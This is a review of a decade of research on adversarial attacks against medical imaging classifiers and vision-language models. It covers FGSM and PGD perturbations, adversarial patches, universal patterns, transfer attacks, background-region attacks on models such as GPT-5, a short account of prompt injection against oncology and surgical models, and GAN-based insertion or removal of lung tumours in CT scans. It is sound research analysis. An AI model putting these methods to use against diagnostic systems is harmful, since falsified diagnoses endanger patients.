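# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging models: what a decade of research taught and missed

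## Medical image classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial attack on a medical imaging model is a deliberate change to the model's input, intended to make it return a wrong answer. These models take X-rays, retinal photographs, skin photographs, tissue slides or CT scans and return a probability of disease, a diagnosis or, more recently, written text. Attacks on them became a research subject in 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues at Harvard and MIT noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced in April of that year its first approval of an algorithm that makes a diagnosis from an image without a clinician's input. They then showed that classifiers of this general type fail under attack. Because the classifiers were taken almost unchanged from work on ordinary photographs,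 the attack methods could be too.

### From pixels to a probability

In the late 2010s, most groups built medical image classifiers the same way. They started with a convolutional neural network, whose layers slide small filters across an image to pick out edges, textures and larger patterns. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of roughly one million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer and continued training it on scans, a step called fine-tuning.

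Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, built a typical example, a pneumonia detector. They started from a 121-layer network with ImageNet weights and fine-tuned it on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, whose labels software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They first shrank every X-ray to 224×224 pixels. A network designed for colour photographs expects three values per pixel, so one X-ray enters as 224×224×3 = 150,528 numbers. The layers reduce these to a single score $z$, and a fixed function, the sigmoid, converts the score to a probability:

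$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −3 gives about 5% and a score of +3 about 95%. (Where a classifier must choose among several diagnoses, a related function, softmax, turns one score per diagnosis into probabilities that sum to 100%.)

Training uses a number called the loss, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's millions of parameters increased slightly, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The same method can calculate how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the attacks described below need little computation.

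Researchers usually grade a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four diseased-healthy pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. A version of CheXNet for 14 diseases had AUCs ranging from 73% for infiltration to 94% for emphysema. An attack can push the AUC far below 50%, and it reaches zero when every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a clinic would get, since that depends on where the clinic sets its cut-off.

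Starting from ImageNet weights added little accuracy. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard network, to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It reached an AUC of 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% from scratch, and a network about a twentieth of its size reached 95.8%. The practice may also have made these systems less secure. Finlayson and colleagues argued that when nearly every published system fine-tunes one of a few public networks, an attacker can more easily prepare an attack on one system that also works on another.

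### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong, usually without a person noticing anything wrong. The idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when two groups studying spam filters showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past the filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelt suspicious words and padded their emails with innocent ones.

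Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that they occur in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image to a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried they found one that was hard to see. Their experiments on handwritten digits show that this differs from ordinary sensitivity to noise. A classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Changes computed against a particular classifier, with about a sixteenth of the spread of that noise, reduced its accuracy to zero.

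They also tested images altered to fool one network on other networks, some of which misclassified them too. The rate of this effect, called transfer, varied widely between pairs of digit classifiers, with 2% to 87% of the altered images causing errors in the second classifier.

The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

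$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of numbers, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single value may change. So FGSM changes every value by the full budget, in whichever direction increases the loss.

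One step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, normally those that move no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the result to the allowed range around the original image. If a pixel began at brightness 100 and $\varepsilon$ is two levels, the projection changes a value of 103 to 102. The attack commonly starts from a random point within the allowed range.

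Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason to treat PGD as a serious test. For each of several images, they restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used only digits and small photographs, and the claim remains a conjecture. Still, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, described PGD as the attack that researchers normally regard as the strongest of its class.

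### Why a change of one brightness level can be enough

An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. Even a change this small could alter a diagnosis. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Take a linear classifier with the 150,528 inputs of a 224×224 colour image and an average weight of 0.01, ignoring plus and minus signs. Raise every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the score by a trivial 0.00004 on average, but all of them push the same way:

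$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \, m \, n = \frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. An image with a 5% probability of disease has a score of about −2.94. Adding 5.9 gives 2.96, and the sigmoid turns that into 95%. (The sum ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and have no room to move in one direction.)

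Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, choosing the direction of each input's change by coin flip typically moves the score by about 0.015, which raises the 5% to 5.1% at most. The number of inputs matters as much as the direction. A 28×28 grey image has only 784 inputs, so with the same weights, the worst possible change of one level moves its score by 0.03.

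Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the arithmetic applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that this makes them vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This weakens the explanation for deep networks, although FGSM does work on them. The linear example shows that many invisible changes can add up to a large one, but at best it partly explains why a particular X-ray classifier fails.

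### Threat models

Whether an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. A threat model states who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because some attacker is always strong enough to beat it. They list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In medicine, the attacker's identity should be listed separately, because a surgeon, an insurer and an intruder on the hospital network reach the image at different points and benefit from different errors.

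An attacker may want the model to make any error or one particular error. In a yes-or-no diagnosis these goals are the same, because the only wrong answer is the opposite one, but the attacker can still choose between causing false alarms and causing missed diagnoses. Some attackers have other goals, such as putting the system out of service or extracting private training data.

An attacker may alter the image when the model is used, or alter the training data months earlier, which is called poisoning. Most medical experiments let the attacker alter the image but cap the change at $\varepsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede that this cap matches real threats poorly, but they defend it on the grounds that a model which fails under so tight a limit will almost certainly fail under looser ones. That seems a sound reason to test models this way, but the cap is a poor guide to how attackers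 behave. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes real cases from face recognition and phishing detection in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. People wore masks and wigs to get past identity checks. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

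Of the parts of a threat model, medical papers vary the attacker's knowledge most explicitly. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient in FGSM or PGD exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters. Many black-box attackers prepare the attack on a surrogate model of their own and count on it transferring to the target. Others send the target many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the changes in its outputs, which according to NIST typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods.

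*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research often treats each piece of knowledge as either present or absent, but an attacker can also have partial knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" of an image classifier knows its task, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of data its makers used. NIST uses "gray-box" for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. Finlayson and colleagues labelled their 2018 attacks black-box, but the attacks fit NIST's gray-box description because the team prepared them on a separately trained network of the same design. A black-box result in a medical paper can therefore depend on the attacker knowing a good deal about the model.

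### Three ways to corrupt a reading

FGSM and PGD change an X-ray's pixels without visibly changing the anatomy. A radiologist still reads the altered image correctly, so only the model makes the error, and a second reading by a human can in principle catch it.

An attacker can instead change the anatomy shown in the image by adding or removing a tumour, which misleads people as well as classifiers. The usual idea of robustness does not cover this attack, because a classifier that reports a convincingly forged tumour has classified the image correctly, even though the image is false. Carlini and colleagues therefore place changes that alter an image's meaning outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. Protecting against such changes requires establishing where the image came from.

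The newest attack method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places written commands in the material a model reads. It targets vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used prompt injection with cancer images and had no access to any model's parameters. The method does not work on a classifier like CheXNet, which processes lettering on an X-ray as more pixels, not as instructions. Vision-language models are also vulnerable to pixel changes.

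### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- **April 2018:** The FDA announces its first approval of an algorithm that diagnoses from images without a clinician's input.
- **2018:** Finlayson and colleagues publish attacks on classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer.
- **February 2019:** Carlini and colleagues issue guidance on testing defences, after attackers had quickly broken most published ones.
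- **July 2019:** Ma and colleagues report that simple detectors separate attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUC above 98%.
- **July 2024:** NIST counts more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021, across all fields.
- **February 2025:** Clusmann and colleagues publish their prompt injection tests on four vision-language models.
- **February 2026:** Theoretical work on the original problem continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).
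- **April 2026:** Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, alter background regions of medical images imperceptibly and obtain plausible wrong diagnoses from a range of vision-language models without access to their parameters.
- **July 2026:** Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extend prompt injection to video, with four models and 100 surgical clips.

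## Small pixel changes, with and without access to the model

### The first medical experiments

Finlayson and colleagues modelled three classifiers on the best-known successes of medical deep learning. They were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) advanced enough to need a specialist in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up skin photographs. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on public images. They classified 88% to 95% of unaltered test images correctly.

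The team attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD and a budget ε of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness levels. They judged the changes invisible but did not test this on clinicians. The table shows accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.0% (91.0%) | 94.9% (93.7%) | 87.6% (85.8%) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
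| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.2%) | 15.1% (1.4%) | 37.9% (7.1%) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0%) | 9.7% (0.4%) | 1.4% (0%) |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% (82.8%) | 92.1% (53.9%) | 67.5% (48.2%) |

With access to the model's parameters, PGD succeeded on every test image. The classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers rounds to 100%, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would probably have missed these errors.

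In the black-box test, the retina classifier got about one image in 10,000 right. The skin classifier got 37.9% right, but its AUC of 7.1% means it scored most melanomas below most harmless moles.

PGD has a practical drawback for an attacker, who needs digital access to each image before the model receives it. An adversarial patch avoids this. It is a small picture that the attacker computes once and can then place on any image, in plain view. Its pixels may take any value, so the budget ε doesn't apply. The attacker looks for the patch $\hat{p}$ that makes the desired answer $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible on average:

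$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

$A$ applies the rotation and rescaling $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes it onto an image $x$ at location $l$, and $P$ is the classifier's probability. Because the average covers the whole training set and many positions and angles, the patch also works on new images, more or less wherever it is placed.

Any patch hides part of the image, which might cause errors by itself. As a control, the team made "natural patches" from the real images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the desired diagnosis. Accuracy with these patches stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. The team rightly concluded that adversarial patches are far more potent, but accuracy understates the damage from the natural patches. Pasting in this real image content lowered the AUC to 54% on X-rays and 48% on skin images, which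 means the classifier ranked patients about as well as guessing would. Adversarial patches reversed the ranking in these two tasks. X-ray accuracy stayed high with natural patches because healthy X-rays far outnumber those showing a pneumothorax in the collection, so a classifier can be right on nearly all of them by labelling almost every image healthy.

On X-rays and skin images, black-box patches also worked better than black-box PGD, presumably because nothing limits how strongly a patch can change the pixels it covers. However, anyone looking at the image can see the patch. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that someone could attach a patch to a camera lens, but they tested only digital patches.

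Two other papers from 2018 suggest that these black-box results were unusually strong. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) tested ten attacks on two networks with different designs, both trained from scratch to distinguish X-rays with disease from those without. The networks classified 70% to 73% of 200 test images correctly. In the white-box setting, five gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and PGD, reduced accuracy to 1% or less. When the team prepared these attacks on one network and tried them on the other, accuracy was 43% to 59%, which is roughly the level of guessing because the test set held nearly equal numbers of diseased and healthy X-rays. The transferred attacks made the classifier useless but did not control its answers, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' attacks nearly did.

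One of the five cruder attacks blurred each X-ray just enough to change the answer. It cut accuracy to between 3% and 6%, but people could easily spot most of the blurred images. Another changed a single pixel and failed on every X-ray, although other researchers had used it successfully on colour photographs. That failure fits the linear example in the previous section, in which each pixel contributes very little.

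Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used only black-box attacks and found that networks that perform equally well on clean images differed greatly under attack. In a test with ten types of skin lesion, three kinds of attack reduced accuracy on average from 81% to 63% for Inception V4, a very deep network, and from 80% to 56% for MobileNet, a compact one. Inception V3 started lower, at 71%, but fell only to 64%. The effect varied widely between attacks. MobileNet's accuracy fell to between 21% and 34% under FGSM but stayed at 66% or more under the other two attacks, which change the image less.

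The same paper extended the attacks to segmentation, in which a network assigns every point of a brain scan to an anatomical structure. Segmentation is usually measured by the Dice score, the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, where 100% is a perfect match. U-Net and DenseNet, two common designs, both scored 86% on clean scans. Under attack, U-Net fell to 45% and DenseNet to 67%. Random noise that changed the scans about as visibly lowered DenseNet's score by only one point. A hospital comparing the two on ordinary test results could not have known that U-Net was much more fragile.

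### Are medical models easier to attack?

Ma and colleagues tested how small a change could be and still fool a model. They repeated the three tasks of Finlayson and colleagues with the same type of network and full access to it, and varied the maximum change per pixel from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and X-rays and 0.4% on skin images. A single FGSM step of the same size reduced it to 1.2% on retinal photographs, 1.9% on X-rays and 30% on skin images. On X-rays, PGD still succeeded more than 99% of the time at 0.3/255.

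That last result would be hard to use in practice. A change of 0.3/255 is less than one brightness level, so saving the altered X-ray in an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. The attack works only for someone who can pass unrounded numbers directly to the network. The X-ray classifier was also weak even on unaltered images, with an AUC of 61%, compared with 94% for its counterpart in the 2018 experiments.

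Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than ordinary photographs, which they cited as needing a budget of more than 8/255. Other papers, such as *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), treated this as an established result. But Ma and colleagues were comparing different kinds of attack. The medical attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, and there were only two possible answers. The figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, in which the attacker has to produce one particular label out of 1,000.

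A linear classifier shows why this matters. Suppose it gives the correct class $y$ the score $z_y$ and another class $k$ the score $z_k$, using weights $w_y$ and $w_k$. If no input may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can close the gap between the scores by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The budget needed to reach class $k$ is therefore

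$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_1}$$

A targeted attack needs a perturbation of size $\varepsilon_k$ to reach its chosen class $k$, while an untargeted attack needs only the smallest $\varepsilon_k$ among all the wrong classes. These are equal when there are two classes, but they can differ greatly when there are 1,000, since changing a prediction from one dog breed to a similar breed should take a much smaller perturbation than changing it to a teapot. A fair comparison would use untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and Ma and colleagues did not report that figure.

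Their own data suggest it might have contradicted their conclusion. They also trained X-ray classifiers with three and four classes, and attacked these and the two-class model with FGSM at 0.3/255. Accuracy under attack was 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. Part of the decline is due to lower accuracy on clean images (94%, 90% and 84%), but Ma and colleagues interpreted it as showing that more classes make a model easier to attack. By that logic, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 classes, should be easier to fool than a two-class medical one, at least for an attacker who will accept any error.

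They offered two explanations for the supposed difference. The first is texture. The pixels to which the output is most sensitive covered a larger area in some medical images than in photographs, perhaps because biological tissue is full of fine detail unrelated to the diagnosis. They called this a partial explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

Ma and colleagues gave more weight to a second explanation, that networks built for ImageNet are too large for medical tasks. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, medical images produced much simpler patterns than photographs did, which suggested that a smaller network would be enough. They then moved away from example images in two attack directions and plotted the loss at each point. The loss rose far more steeply around the medical images. This is the best evidence for a real difference because it doesn't depend on the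 mismatched ImageNet figure, but it doesn't show that network size is the cause. Ma and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train networks of several sizes on the same medical images and attack each one. The closest experiment is the skin experiment of Paschali and colleagues, where the compact network lost the most accuracy. That result counts against the explanation, but only weakly, because the attacks were transferred and the networks differed in more than size.

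On balance, the experiments show that medical classifiers fail under tiny pixel changes when the attacker has access to the model. They are as easy to break as other undefended networks of the time, but it has not been proven that they are easier.

### What an outsider can do

Few attackers would have access to a hospital's model. Without it, success depends largely on how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles the target. In the black-box test by Finlayson and colleagues, the two networks were very similar, with the same design and ImageNet starting weights. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that this study and the two others from 2018 also trained the surrogate and target on the same data. They set out to measure how much each of these similarities contributes to an attack's success.

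They used three public collections: retinal photographs, chest X-rays and small patches of lymph node tissue used to detect the spread of breast cancer. They split each development set in half by patient, so that the surrogate and target could be trained on different patients. They trained two designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, either from ImageNet weights or from scratch, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. The attacker could not query the target. Each pixel could change by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, about two and a half brightness levels. As a check, they randomly shuffled the pixel changes within each image, and the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by at most one point. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs.

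| Surrogate and target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, target with ImageNet weights | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| No attack, target from scratch | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Same design and data, both with ImageNet weights | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Same design and data, both from scratch | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Different design, same data, both with ImageNet weights | 24% | 50% | 75% |
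| Different design, same data, both from scratch | 55% | 64% | 71% |
| Same design, different data, both from scratch | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Different design and data, both from scratch | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| As above, with half as much data for the surrogate | 80% | 69% | 71% |

When both networks started from ImageNet weights, the attack completely reversed the retina classifier's ranking of patients, as it had in 2018, but without those weights it left the classifier near guessing. Shared ImageNet weights still helped the attack when the two networks had different designs, so the advantage can't come only from starting with identical weights. Both networks needed ImageNet weights for this advantage, and if only one had them, the AUC for retinal images stayed at 63% or above.

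On tissue images the effect was reversed, and networks trained from scratch were easier to attack. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was larger where pre-training helped more. ImageNet weights raised the clean AUC by eight points on retinal photographs, three on X-rays and none on tissue. The researchers suggest that networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful, and that this makes the networks more alike. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks.

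Training the surrogate on different data weakened the attack in all three tasks when the surrogate and target had the same design. When the designs differed, using different data made a clear further difference only for retinal photographs. The bottom row is closest to a real outsider, who would have a different model design, data from other patients and a smaller dataset. This attacker lowered the retina classifier's AUC from 86% to 80%, which is a nuisance but doesn't give the attacker control over the diagnosis. Even this result may overstate what an outsider could do, because both halves of the data came from the same public collection, and a real hospital's images would probably differ more.

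Private data offer less protection if the target uses ImageNet weights. In another experiment, the target was trained on a small "private" set of about 3,900 retinal photographs, and the surrogate on 39,000 photographs of other patients. When both models started from ImageNet weights, the attack cut the target's AUC from 88% to 13%, or to 45% if their architectures differed. On X-rays and tissue images, the same attacks lowered AUC by at most 11 points. The attacks barely affected targets trained from scratch in any of the tasks.

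So a developer could block most of the transfer by giving up ImageNet weights. Bortsova and colleagues recommend considering this for systems that are attractive to attackers, along with unusual network designs and secrecy about how the system was built, provided that performance doesn't suffer much. But performance did suffer in the case where giving up the weights would help most. The retina classifier trained from scratch on the small set had a clean AUC of 61%, which is too low for clinical use, against 88% with ImageNet weights. Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet weights add almost nothing, but they used a much larger retinal collection. The option therefore seems realistic only for developers with a lot of data.

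Bortsova and colleagues concluded from these experiments that without access to the model, medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". On X-rays, a budget of 0.02 was already faintly visible to them, and stronger black-box attacks needed larger changes. The researchers judged visibility by eye and with a numerical similarity measure, and said a blinded study with medical experts would be better. A more important limit is that the experiments did not allow queries, so they left out methods available to an outsider who can submit images and see the resulting scores.

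### One pattern for every image

PGD computes a new change for each image. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested universal perturbations, faint patterns that an attacker computes once and adds to every image. Unlike a patch, the pattern covers the whole image and has a limit on its strength. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern, goes through the training images in random order and adds an FGSM step for each, keeping the total within the limit.

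They tried this on seven network designs and three tasks: classifying seven types of skin lesion, four retinal conditions in cross-sectional scans, and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pixels could change by up to about 10 brightness levels in skin images and X-rays and 15 in retinal scans. These limits were several times those above, although the team described the patterns as almost imperceptible. Against Inception V3, one pattern changed the diagnosis of 90% of skin images, 74% of retinal scans and 80% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 12%, 3% and 3%.

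The attacked models put most skin images and retinal scans into a few classes, so the share of diagnoses changed can understate the damage. If half the patients in a two-class test are healthy and the attacked model calls everyone healthy, the pattern has changed only about 50% of the diagnoses, but the model can no longer tell sick patients from healthy ones. The X-ray attack had a success rate of only about 50% against VGG16 and VGG19, two older designs, but both were giving nearly every patient the same answer.

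An attacker can also choose which diagnosis the model gives. A pattern designed to produce a melanoma diagnosis made Inception V3 give that diagnosis to 94% of all skin images, compared with 12% with a random pattern. For pneumonia, the figures were 93% and 47%.

All of this required the model's parameters. Untargeted patterns that Hirano and colleagues prepared on Inception V3 changed about 45% of skin diagnoses, 10% of X-ray diagnoses and 2% of retinal diagnoses when applied to the other designs. Targeted patterns did no better than chance on the other designs. Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, found that changes tailored to a single retinal image often carried over between designs with ImageNet weights, but the tasks and attack methods differ, so the results may not conflict. Still, a universal pattern seems mainly useful to someone who already has the model, because it saves computing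 a new attack for every patient.

However, the attacker does not need medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed patterns from 100,000 everyday photographs. These patterns changed about 80% of skin diagnoses and 50% of X-ray diagnoses by an Inception V3 network pretrained on ImageNet. They changed 40% to 60% of retinal scan diagnoses when larger pixel changes were allowed. Keeping patient images confidential therefore does not prevent the attack if the model is public.

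ImageNet weights appear to be part of the reason here too. Against networks trained from scratch, patterns from photographs changed only 50% of skin diagnoses and 22% of X-ray diagnoses, even when the pixel changes could be twice as large. Patterns from medical images changed 93% and 46%. The retinal scans were an exception, as both kinds of pattern changed about 75% of diagnoses. Minagi and colleagues argue that attackers will often be able to get a model's parameters, because many research groups publish them and hospitals may share models where they can't share patient data. Their argument is reasonable for open research models but has little bearing on commercial products whose makers keep the parameters secret.

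### Pixel attacks on vision-language models

The question of shared components comes up again with vision-language models, which use an encoder to convert the image into numbers that the language model can process. Some public encoders are widely used. MedFocusLeak, an attack that Ghosh and colleagues published in April 2026, prepares its pixel changes on four public versions of CLIP, a type of encoder trained to match images with captions.

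First, GPT-4 writes a wrong but plausible diagnosis for the image, and the attack converts this text into a target picture. A segmentation program then outlines the region that matters for the real diagnosis. The attack leaves that region unchanged and adjusts pixels in up to ten square patches of background by up to 16/255, until the CLIP encoders represent the medical image much as they represent the target picture.

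A further term in the loss concerns attention, the set of weights that determines how strongly each part of the image influences the generated text. If $A_{\text{fg}}$ is the total attention on the diagnostic region and $A_{\text{bg}}$ the total on the altered background, the attack minimises

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\big(\log A_{\text{fg}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{match}}$ falls as the image comes to resemble the target picture and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Minimising the second part draws attention away from the disease and towards the background. It contributes a good deal: without it, the attack's score against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

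The team tested 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin photographs, on six models. Two were general open models (InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL), two were medical (BioMedLLaMA-Vision and MedVLM-R1) and two were commercial (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). These are the scores for chest X-rays, next to the best of five earlier attacks:

| Model | Best earlier attack | Ghosh and colleagues |
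| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL 8B | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BioMedLLaMA-Vision | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

To produce GPT-5's score of 0.46, GPT-4 compared GPT-5's reports on the clean and the altered image and rated how far the findings had moved towards a different but still plausible diagnosis. The score doesn't mean that GPT-5 failed on 46% of X-rays, and it doesn't depend on whether the first report was correct. GPT-4 had also written the false diagnoses, so it was rating attacks that it had helped to design. The main comparison is with other attacks and doesn't include random noise of the same size as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a score reflects ordinary variation between two reports.

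The classification test is easier to interpret. It used 100 chest X-rays and counted any wrong category as a success. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLLaMA-Vision. In a brain scan example, the report changed from describing a possible tumour to describing a normal brain.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of attack. MedFocusLeak beat the best earlier method by 0.03 to 0.09 on X-rays, while the gap between the most and least affected models was 0.42. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower scores of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini to the models' reasoning abilities. Or the encoders in some models may resemble CLIP less, which would fit what Bortsova and colleagues found for classifiers. Google and OpenAI don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to check.

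Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent or unclear. According to the paper's text, the best earlier attack on GPT-5 scored 0.225 on a combined measure of misdirection and image similarity, and the new attack nearly doubled that to 0.408. But the results table lists an earlier attack at 0.330, which makes the improvement about a quarter. In the ultrasound results, the columns for GPT-5 and BioMedLLaMA-Vision are labeled "predicted", so they may be estimates rather than measurements.

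The claim that clinicians would not notice the changes is also too strong. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated how well the altered images preserved the originals. The average was 3.5 out of 5, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes in an image that is still readable and 5 means no visible difference. Two rival attacks in the same test scored 3.1 and 1.5. The attack weakened when the team lowered the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 4/255, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.43 against Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48 to 0.33 against Gemini. The method also needs background in the image, so Ghosh and colleagues expect it to do worse on tissue slides, which have little.

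## Images with disease added, removed or invented

An attacker can also redraw the anatomy, which can mislead doctors as well as models. Bortsova and colleagues considered this in 2020 but left it out of their experiments because they thought pixel noise was more feasible and therefore more likely. Noise kept within a small limit always looks realistic. They argued that a program that adds or removes signs of disease may be hard to train, need a lot of data, change structures the attacker wanted to keep, and produce an image that looks wrong.

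That judgement was already doubtful, since another team had automated such changes in 2019. General-purpose image generators have since made most of it outdated, at least for flat images such as X-rays.

### How a network draws or erases a tumour

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added lung cancer to CT scans and removed it from them. A CT scan is a three-dimensional image made of X-ray slices. Their program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the attacker keeps only the generator.

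In CT-GAN the generator learns in-painting, which means filling a hole in an image so that the result fits its surroundings. The training program cuts a small cube of lung from a real scan and blanks out the middle. Call the original cube $x$ and the blanked one $x^*$. The generator $G$ fills the hole. The discriminator $D$ receives the blanked cube along with either the original or the generator's version, and estimates the probability that it is looking at the original. In its standard form, the contest is

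$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x^*, x) + \log\big(1 - D(x^*, G(x^*))\big)\big]$$

Training the discriminator raises this quantity, and training the generator lowers it. The generator can lower it only by producing tissue that the discriminator mistakes for real.

The formula has no term for cancer, so what the generator draws depends on its training examples. Mirsky and colleagues therefore trained two GANs. The first was trained only on cubes with a large nodule (a round lump that may be cancer) in the middle, at least 10 mm across, and learned to fill every hole with a large nodule. The second was trained only on harmless nodules of less than 3 mm, so it fills holes with tissue that looks healthy. To erase a tumour, the program blanks it out and fills the gap with the second generator. To add one, it blanks out healthy lung and uses the first.

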